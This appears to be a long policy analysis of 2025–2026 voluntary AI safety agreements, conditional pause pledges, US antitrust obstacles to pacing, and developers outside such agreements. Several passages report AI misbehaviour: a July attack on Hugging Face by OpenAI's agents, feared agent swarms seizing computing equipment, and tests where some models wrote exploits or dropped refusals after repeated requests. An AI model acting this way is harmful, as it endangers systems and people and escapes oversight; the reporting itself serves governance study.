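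The declaration from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 shows that general wording can also lose supporters. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the text, which called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain refused because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity and diversity. More detail about security might have satisfied Britain, but it would not have won over the United States, which objected to the declaration's aims.

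### Drafting choices that seem to help

The texts that companies helped write, or at least signed, share some drafting habits. Each habit makes it easier for a hesitant company to agree, though none has to weaken the text.

Several of the texts praise AI prominently. The Dumfries House Principles call AI "an essential engine of human progress". In A Haber's summary, the Paris Call begins with the unprecedented opportunities that responsible AI offers for economic, scientific and social progress, then turns to risk. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* quotes a passage that puts protecting societies alongside "enabling research, innovation and the wider use of AI". A company that sells AI can sign such a text without seeming to admit fault. The praise does not itself weaken safety, but a company can later quote it against a demand to slow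 down.

A text can also require a result and leave the company to choose the method. Under the accord, an internal team checks that the controls are "operating as intended", in Infosecurity Magazine's words, but the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so a firm with weak controls can pass. Drafters have good reason to allow this flexibility, because methods of testing AI change quickly and one chosen in 2025 might be useless now. The Code also lets companies choose their methods, but requires them to explain the choice to a regulator.

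General verbs allow people who disagree to accept the same sentence. Under the Dumfries House Principles, developers and deployers should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National. A developer can read this as placing most of the responsibility on the customer who deployed the model, while the customer can read it the opposite way. The principle on prudence works similarly. Osborne said developers are responsible for making sure that "safety sets the pace of progress", which comes close to pacing. Huang had argued against a coordinated pause, yet Nvidia also supports the principles.

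None of the four texts sets a common limit, such as a level of hacking ability at which every company must stop. Stanciuc notes in an article on the Paris Call that "there are no shared risk limits". Agreeing on a limit is technically hard. A limit would also show each company how close its models were to reaching it, and the closest company would have the strongest reason to object. In autumn 2026 that would probably have been OpenAI, which had rated its own model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

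Leaving out a reporting duty helps in a different way, because the company can then decide later how much to do. Freedom Bunker describes the Dumfries House Principles as having "no enforcement and no reporting requirement". The Paris Call is more demanding, since its signatories agreed to publish evaluation results. But the commitment covers only results that are "not sensitive", and it seems the developer would often make that judgement.

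Some of the firmest wording applies to people outside the AI companies. Under the Dumfries House Principles, armies, courts, hospitals and police forces would be mainly responsible for ensuring that humans make decisions about life and liberty, and governments would have to negotiate the red lines. AI developers can support both without changing how they train their models, although a developer that sells to the military might lose some business. Under the Paris Call, governments would likewise clarify liability and protect whistleblowers. Companies stand to gain from the legal certainty, so this part of the text resembles an exchange.

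James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, credited the King's "unique convening power" for the Dumfries House gathering. In an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI says he thinks an invitation to Buckingham Palace carries a certain cachet. He adds that Britain has a voice in AI without being one of the two countries that lead it. A company from either of those countries can accept a British text without appearing to side with the other. Trump's accord also had an impressive host, but his influence over the companies comes more from power than prestige. A convener with only prestige can bring executives together but has little means of holding them to anything afterwards.

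**Private negotiation.** The Dumfries House Principles came out of "confidential discussions", according to IT-Online. In private, an executive can suggest a concession without it being reported in the press, and can drop an objection without embarrassment. The King said that despite the disagreement there had been "a remarkable willingness to listen". But outsiders can't tell which stronger sentences the companies removed. The European drafters published three drafts and most of the leading developers still signed, so privacy is evidently not essential.

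A text from September 2026 suggests what drafters write when they don't need companies' signatures. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September, and 22 political leaders endorsed it. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, enough access for independent evaluators to assess risks, and possibly a new United Nations institution. Finland, Norway and Canada backed this text and signed the Paris Call seven weeks later. In the Paris Call, developers promise to let experts evaluate their models, but it apparently doesn't require them to do so before deployment.

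The presence of the companies may explain this difference, but the earlier text was also an appeal to others. Leaders can easily ask for mandatory testing when somebody else will have to pay for it. The leaders did not commit their own countries to a law, and the September text is not binding either.

### Outside testing at three levels of precision

The effect of wording is easier to see if the subject stays the same. The commitment to outside testing appears in three of the four texts. In its most general form it might read:

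> Developers should support independent evaluation of their most advanced models.

Hardly any company would refuse this wording, because "support" could mean paying for a research prize and "evaluation" could take place a year after release. Safety groups and researchers would object that a company could comply without changing anything. A government that wants practical clarity, as Britain did in February 2025, might object too. Even a careful developer has reason to be dissatisfied, because it would learn nothing from the text about its rivals' plans.

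A more precise version might be:

> Before releasing its most capable model so far, a developer will let a qualified outside evaluator test the model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The developer will give the evaluator enough access and time to reach a conclusion, and will publish a summary of the findings.

Companies would now worry about access, which Diario Huarpe describes as one of the main tensions in the Paris debate. Researchers want deep, unrestricted access so that they can audit systems rigorously, while companies argue that too much openness exposes vulnerabilities or sensitive data. Lawyers would dislike the words "qualified" and "enough" because a company could break the promise without knowing it. Meta raised a similar worry about legal uncertainty when it refused the Code. Safety groups would prefer this version to the general one, but would notice that the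 developer chooses the evaluator and can release the model whatever the evaluator concludes.

The strictest version would close those gaps:

> A developer will give the final version of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to two evaluators chosen by a public body. The evaluators will have the model for at least 30 days, with and without its safeguards. No customer may use the model until both evaluators have reported. If either finds that the model can carry out an attack from the agreed list, the developer will hold it back until a repeat test finds that it can't. The evaluators will publish their reports within 14 days.

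Most frontier developers would probably object to this. A 30-day delay is long when several rivals may launch in the meantime. Huang's argument that each company is responsible for its own deployments applies directly, because here an outsider can stop a release. Developers of open-weight models would also complain that the test without safeguards would often decide whether they could release a model at all, since anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. The Trump administration, which wants companies to police themselves, would see the public body as a regulator.

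Some people who favour strict rules would object too. A threshold based on computing operations misses smaller models that better training methods have made dangerous, and a company could stop just below it. Evaluators might not have enough trained staff to test several models in the same month. Criminals could also learn from the published reports which attacks work.

The strict version would at least let each company see whether its rivals were complying. Companies in an assurance game can't rely on a promise to "support" evaluation, because nobody can tell when a rival has broken it. A developer that would gladly wait 30 days if everyone did should therefore prefer the strict version to the general one, though it would still want to know that every serious competitor had accepted the strict version too.

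The real texts fall at different points in this range. The Code resembles the second version but adds exceptions and a regulator. The Paris Call includes the second version's qualified experts and published results but sets no deadline for the tests. The accord's auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, not the model itself. The Dumfries House Principles are less specific about testing than even the general version, if their closest requirement is that AI be safe by design.

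Which version reduces risk most depends on how many companies refuse to sign it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there are five equally dangerous developers, and that the general version reduces a signatory's risk by 2%, the second by 25% and the strict one by 70%. If all five accept the general version, total risk falls by 2%. If four accept the second, it falls by 20%. If only one accepts the strict version, it falls by 14%, so the second version does the most good. But if two accept the strict version, total risk falls by 28%, and the strict version is best. Drafters who assume that strictness will drive companies away could therefore easily choose a version that is too weak. The Code's list of signatories gives some reason to think that strictness drives away fewer companies than such drafters expect when a law backs the text.

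### Whether a mild text leads to a stronger one

The day after the Paris meeting, Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. Signatories face no penalty for breaking it, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Diario Huarpe reports that, for now, the developers themselves keep operational control of the checks.

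A weak text can also do harm if it takes the place of a stronger one. A company that has signed a safety agreement can tell legislators that a law is unnecessary. Trump presented the accord in much this way when he said companies should police themselves. The text of the accord, however, allows for later codification.

Defenders of mild texts reply that people have to start somewhere. In LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*, the King says the Dumfries House Principles "are not, and could never be, the final word". He hopes the relationships formed during the work will make implementation faster and more practical. Arroyo called the launch "the beginning not the end of the AI story". The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use his country's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement that leaders would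 ratify in Manchester in November 2027. Officials and executives who have already spent two months arguing over wording might reach that agreement sooner.

It is plausible that modest principles will be strengthened later, since agreements often do become stricter. The American chemical industry eventually added outside verification to Responsible Care, but that took around a decade and happened in large part because of public criticism. The argument also becomes weaker each time it is repeated. Several leading AI companies had already promised the White House in 2023 that outsiders would test their models before release, so the texts of 2026 aren't really first attempts.

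The next year or two could show who is right. The simplest test is to compare each text with its successor. If the Manchester agreement contains a date, a common risk limit or a minimum period for outside testing, and the companies that supported the Dumfries House Principles support it too, the defenders will have a good case. If it is another set of general verbs, CeSIA's criticism will look justified. If it is strict and the same companies refuse it, that would suggest their earlier support depended on the text being mild.

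As a second test, researchers could compare how many evaluations OpenAI and Anthropic publish in the Paris Call's common repository, and in how much detail, with what Google and Meta publish elsewhere. They would have to measure how each company's publishing has changed since November 2026, as King and Lenox measured change at chemical plants, because the reason OpenAI and Anthropic signed may be that they were already publishing more. With so few companies, even a large difference could be due to chance or to a single new manager.

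Companies' statements to legislators would also help show whether these mild texts make a binding law harder or easier to pass. They make it harder if companies cite the accord or the Paris Call as a reason to reject such a law, and easier if companies ask for a law that makes their rivals do what they themselves have already promised.

Readers could settle some of the argument about how much the companies weakened the texts by comparing them with earlier drafts. Anyone can compare the European drafts and see that the drafters made the assessment of discrimination optional. The Ditchley Foundation could allow the same comparison for the Dumfries House Principles by publishing the first version it showed to the companies.

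## Promises that depend on rivals, and competition law

A company that would follow a strict principle only if its rivals did the same can write that condition into its promise. Such a promise needs a trigger, someone to judge whether it has occurred, and a consequence. If the consequence is a pause, the companies also need a rule for ending it.

Some of these promises take effect when rivals act, as in "we will stop if the others stop", while others lapse, as in "we will keep these safeguards unless a competitor releases a model without them".

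In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A few months earlier, it had dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Anthropic's conditions would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

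Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme that answers most of these questions. As Felstead describes it, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

### How conditional promises fail

If five companies each promise to pause once the other four have paused, all five can keep that promise forever without anyone pausing. Something similar happened in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months. Felstead points out that none did, and that none could be confident the others would follow.

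A shared start date helps, and so does requiring fewer rivals to join before the pact takes effect. Suppose a company thinks each of its four rivals has a 90% chance of joining, independently of the others. If the pact needs all four, the chance that it takes effect is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If any three are enough, the chance is about 95%, but one rival may remain outside.

A promise that lapses when a rival breaks the rules has the opposite weakness, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to conclude that a rival has broken them. Even an honest company with a 10% chance of wrongly concluding this about each of four compliant rivals will see at least one breach about 34% of the time. If it then relaxes its own safeguards, its rivals' promises may lapse too.

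### Three clauses from company documents

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most drastic clause of this type. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter, as reproduced on a page titled *Mission culture values*, leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

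The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and how close it is to building AGI. The promise also applies only if the rival gets close "before we do", which requires a clear leader. When the lead changes every few weeks, OpenAI can reasonably say that nobody is ahead of it. And because OpenAI would have to stop competing, its investors and staff would have every reason to dispute that the condition had been met.

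It is unclear whether the Charter's promise still stands. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much milder than the Charter's promise, since a company can collaborate with a rival and still compete with it. OpenAI also promises in *Our principles* to be open about when and why its principles change, so it ought to say so if it has abandoned the Charter's promise.

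OpenAI added the second clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI says it will confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

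Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of these conditions, because it prevents OpenAI from invoking the clause quietly. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met, and "more protective" only means more protective than the least careful developer. If that developer's safeguards stop half of all attempts at misuse, OpenAI could in principle go from stopping 95% to stopping 60% and still meet that condition.

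The reasoning behind the clause also applies better to some dangers than to others. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, a second model offering the same help may add little harm. But each system that escapes its developer's control is a new danger. OpenAI was still rating models under the framework in November 2026, but it is uncertain whether the version it used still included the clause.

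Google DeepMind's version is vaguer. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 states that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless other developers also apply them. It adds that Google's own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. The point about value is fair for protection against theft, which achieves less if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. But the framework does not specify what would trigger the condition, who would judge whether it had been met, or what would follow. If Google followed the framework less strictly, nobody could establish whether it had invoked the condition. Google DeepMind revised the framework in September 2025, and it is uncertain how much of this wording is still in force.

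### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic tried to turn such conditions into a plan for the whole industry (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

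He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits these outside assessors. Anthropic committed to this step alone, without waiting for rivals, and asked governments to require it of the others.
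2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The law firm Holland & Knight gives examples of what the second step might involve. Companies could agree that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass particular alignment tests before anyone develops it further. They could also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

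For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds a full pause as the fourth and highest level.

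Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its computers are training a successor model or answering users' questions. The objection is serious for agreements between states but weaker for agreements between companies that let in embedded evaluators, a step Amodei called the key to verifying any promise about pace.

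### The responses

Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. He also welcomed a federal framework, ABC News reports, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither his reply nor Elon Musk's fully endorses the plan. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the plan within hours.

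Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among these early supporters. Later that month he signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside auditors but not for slower progress. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had opposed a coordinated pause at Dumfries House, also signed the accord. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers use for training, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

Altman's promise covered only the first step, which a company can take alone. No executive both offered to limit the pace of progress and said what rivals would have to do for the limit to take effect.

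### What the November essays added

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put more weight on law. He proposed that US legislation contain at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic had taken some first steps towards following this framework voluntarily. He also changed his description of the second step from companies coordinating with government support, in September, to governments and industry working together to govern the pace, in November.

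Amodei still regarded a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, so rivals can't observe whether it has been met. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. The answer would show whether rivals are the real obstacle. If Amodei would refuse even then, better verification and new laws would not bring Anthropic into a pause.

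OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. It calls for limits on how far AI surpasses people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they can still monitor what their models are doing. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress.

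OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which it uses alongside other evaluations. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a passage has N words or parts of words, and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_N before seeing each one, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A perplexity of 8 means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words.

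A number like this would give Amodei's plan the trigger it lacks, but developers would have to resolve several problems before relying on it. Results depend on the test passage and on how each model divides text into pieces, and a model that saw the passage in training will score too well. Later training can also make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will require some judgement.

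OpenAI also explained why it wants common standards. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. It therefore published its own perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive. This is useful because each rival can do the same without first reaching an agreement. But OpenAI did not say what it would do if other companies passed a threshold without the safeguards.

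### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without considering any justification.

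An agreement among AI companies to delay better models looks a lot like a restriction of output. Holland & Knight says the case would turn on whether a court applied the per se rule or the rule of reason, because a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement judged under the per se rule. Wording also matters, since a promise to "collectively slow capability development" is much riskier than one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

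Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. A professional association of engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers. However, a company's lawyers would first have to advise it to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the actual loss.

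The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead compares several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme and adds the possibility of a law:

| Arrangement | What gives rivals confidence | Risk under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Very little | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | The auditor's checks | Intermediate |
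| The companies sign a pausing agreement | Mutual promises, notices and penalties | High |
| A law requires a pause above a set capability | Public enforcement | Largely removed |

The more useful private arrangements are also more exposed to prosecution. Companies in an assurance game need firm promises, checks and consequences for cheating before they can trust one another, but in court these features help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

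Vague public statements carry some risk too. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the companies' decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent.

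The complaint does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Its weak point may be the claim that there was an agreement, since "Dario is right" does not commit Musk to anything. But such a case can be expensive even for a defendant who wins, which gives other executives a reason to say less about pacing.

### Existing protection and a possible exemption

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some cooperation legal protection. It makes courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the authorities. AI companies could rely on the Act to study together how to monitor models, for example. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, such as a limit on how fast they advance capabilities. Holland & Knight therefore calls the protection partial.

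Companies can also lobby together for a law without breaking the Sherman Act, and they can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable answer would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of competition law may deter even clearly beneficial projects, such as joint safety testing. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, an article published the following March, he argues that policymakers already have the tools to fix this. His suggestions include new official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for enforcing competition law, have since opened a public inquiry on the subject.

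An exemption passed by Congress could go further and declare that specified safety talks, or specified limits on progress, do not breach the Act. Companies could then exchange firm promises and agree on penalties without fear of federal antitrust claims over those agreements. But the exemption would not oblige any company to join, so one that expected to gain by racing alone would still race. Competition authorities outside the United States could also still object. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring companies to stop at set capability thresholds, because companies obeying a law are not conspiring. Such a law would also bind unwilling companies, but in June 2026 he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

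Others think the companies do not need an exemption. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that several existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose ways to organise safety talks under the current government. Altman's statement also suggests that no exemption is needed.

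Much of this disagreement is about what the companies would be doing. Each company can admit evaluators on its own, which Holland & Knight notes requires no coordination between competitors. Joint safety research also has a fairly good legal basis. Altman is probably right about measures like these. The case for an exemption is much stronger for a binding limit on how quickly rivals improve their models, which is the part of pacing that no company can achieve alone.

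### The charge that pacing creates a cartel

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that the established companies would profit from a slowdown. Training each new model is extremely expensive, and a company that cuts its spending alone risks falling behind. If all the leaders slow down together, each can save money without that risk. New companies would face rules that only rich ones can afford to follow. The article compares embedded evaluators to the published prices of nineteenth-century American railways, which let members of a cartel catch each other offering secret discounts.

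That comparison identifies a real difficulty, because companies could use the same checks to confirm that rivals are keeping a safety promise and to police an agreement to hold back better products. The financial part of the argument is less convincing for Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was winning the race, so it had something to lose by slowing down as well as money to save. There was also little sign by early November that companies were restricting output. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that the leading companies had kept releasing advanced models.

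Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to the plan. He thinks every proposal benefits Anthropic, partly because the company already does the testing it wants the government to require of others. He also thinks Anthropic would revise the proposals if they got in its way. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who thinks the agency could already enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively.

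President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns of such self-interest in Amodei's earlier proposal to let the government block models that fail safety tests. The article treats the proposal as a restriction on open models. Such a test could be justified and still hurt Anthropic's competitors that publish open-weight models.

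Amodei answered the general charge in August. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down. His November essay is more specific. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei says federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A cartel seeking legal shelter would be unlikely to ask for either. Amodei also says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

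The objection is strongest against a private agreement that lets the leaders set the pace and decide who must follow it. It is weaker against a public rule that applies only above a high level of capability, because smaller companies could keep improving while the leaders waited. But a newcomer that reached the limit could not overtake the leaders, so the rule would still give them some protection.

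PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies doubt that even a narrow waiver is wise, since it could strengthen the largest firms. Felstead wants safety cooperation to be easier but opposes any general release from competition law. He would allow only a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Congress could, for instance, keep prices and customers out of the talks, require an official to attend and make the exemption expire unless lawmakers vote to renew it.

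## Developers that stay outside an agreement

An exemption from competition law would help companies that want to slow down together, but it would do nothing about a capable developer that stays out. Some of these outsiders are American, such as Meta and xAI, which stayed out of the Paris Call. But most of the American debate is about Chinese companies, which publish the strongest open-weight models and would be outside any agreement limited to democracies.

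### What an outsider can do to an agreement

A developer outside an agreement that keeps going at full speed may overtake the companies inside it. Suppose those companies are six months ahead and slow to half their old speed. The outsider draws level after a year. The companies have taken that year to make six months of progress, so they have gained six extra months for safety work. If they stop instead, the outsider draws level after six months, and they have again gained six months.

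However much the insiders slow down, the most time they can gain before the outsider catches up is the length of their lead. If the lead is m months and the insiders slow to a fraction f of their old speed, the outsider catches up after m/(1 − f) months. The delay gained is (1 − f) times that, which is m.

This limit assumes that the outsider keeps its old speed, but it might slow down too. Followers learn from the leaders' published research, and some train their models on the output of stronger ones (distillation). If the outsider had less to copy and slowed to 80% of its old speed, it would need 20 months to catch insiders working at half speed, and the insiders would gain ten months instead of six.

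An agreement may also break up long before an outsider overtakes its members. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, reports what two models cost to run. On tasks that both solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The longer a leader holds back its next model, the closer such cheap models come in ability to the best one it sells. A leader that loses customers this way is in the same position as the company in the two-company example that keeps its promise when the other does not. An outsider's release could also trigger OpenAI's clause about rivals that release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards.

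An outsider can undo some precautions even if it never takes the lead. If the leaders offer an advanced hacking ability only to selected customers, that restriction loses much of its effect when an outsider openly releases a model with the same ability half a year later. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. As AISI points out, an open release permanently removes these options because nobody can recall or monitor the copies.

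### How far behind the outsiders are

Most estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models on its capabilities index since January. An earlier estimate of its own was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results for narrower abilities, including the October finding on cyber tests.

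| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | The best available since January | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | The same 70 tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | Several | About 7 |
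| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a software flaw. In the longer exercises, a model carries out a whole attack on a simulated network. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it didn't try to maximize their performance.

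AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests the outsiders were catching up. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't continue that trend, though the two organisations use different tests.

A six-month lag also means only that outsiders' best model matches what the leaders had six months earlier. It doesn't show how long outsiders will take to match today's best model. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

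A joint British and American test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suggests that developers outside an agreement may find it hard to match the leading models' hacking ability by imitating them. The test used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measured how far each model got towards exploiting them. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 scored far lower and failed at the hardest levels, though it did better than GLM-5.2. The Decoder suggests that a possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. That would make sense if American models refuse most hacking requests, because an imitator would then have few examples to learn from.

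These estimates are only a rough guide to the gap between American and Chinese companies, because a Chinese developer can keep its best model closed and an American one can have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Four to seven months is a reasonable working figure for models people can use.

### What Chinese developers have accepted

Chinese companies have signed more commitments than the texts of 2026 suggest. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below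 that level. None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework by the deadline, and it is unclear whether any has done so since.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body with close links to the government. They promised to set up teams to manage risks, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety.

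Many of the Alliance's commitments resemble those American companies made to the White House in 2023. The main omission, compared with the Seoul text, is a promise to hold back a model that exceeds a stated limit. DeepSeek, which had not signed in Seoul, signed the Alliance's commitments and soon became one of the best-known developers of open-weight models.

The Chinese text closest to a Western safety framework comes from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published it in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It sets "yellow lines", which give early warning that stronger safeguards are needed, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risks. The framework covers much the same dangers as the EU's Code of Practice.

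The laboratory also tested a range of Chinese and Western models. None crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These results are more informative than a developer's signature on an agreement. However, the framework does not bind Z.ai, Moonshot AI or DeepSeek, which decide for themselves when to release a model.

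Little is known about what Chinese companies do before releasing a model. AISI tested finished Chinese models in July and found that their safeguards did little to hinder it. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied when AISI repeated the request a few times. Kimi K3 helped write exploits and attack systems without objecting, according to The Decoder.

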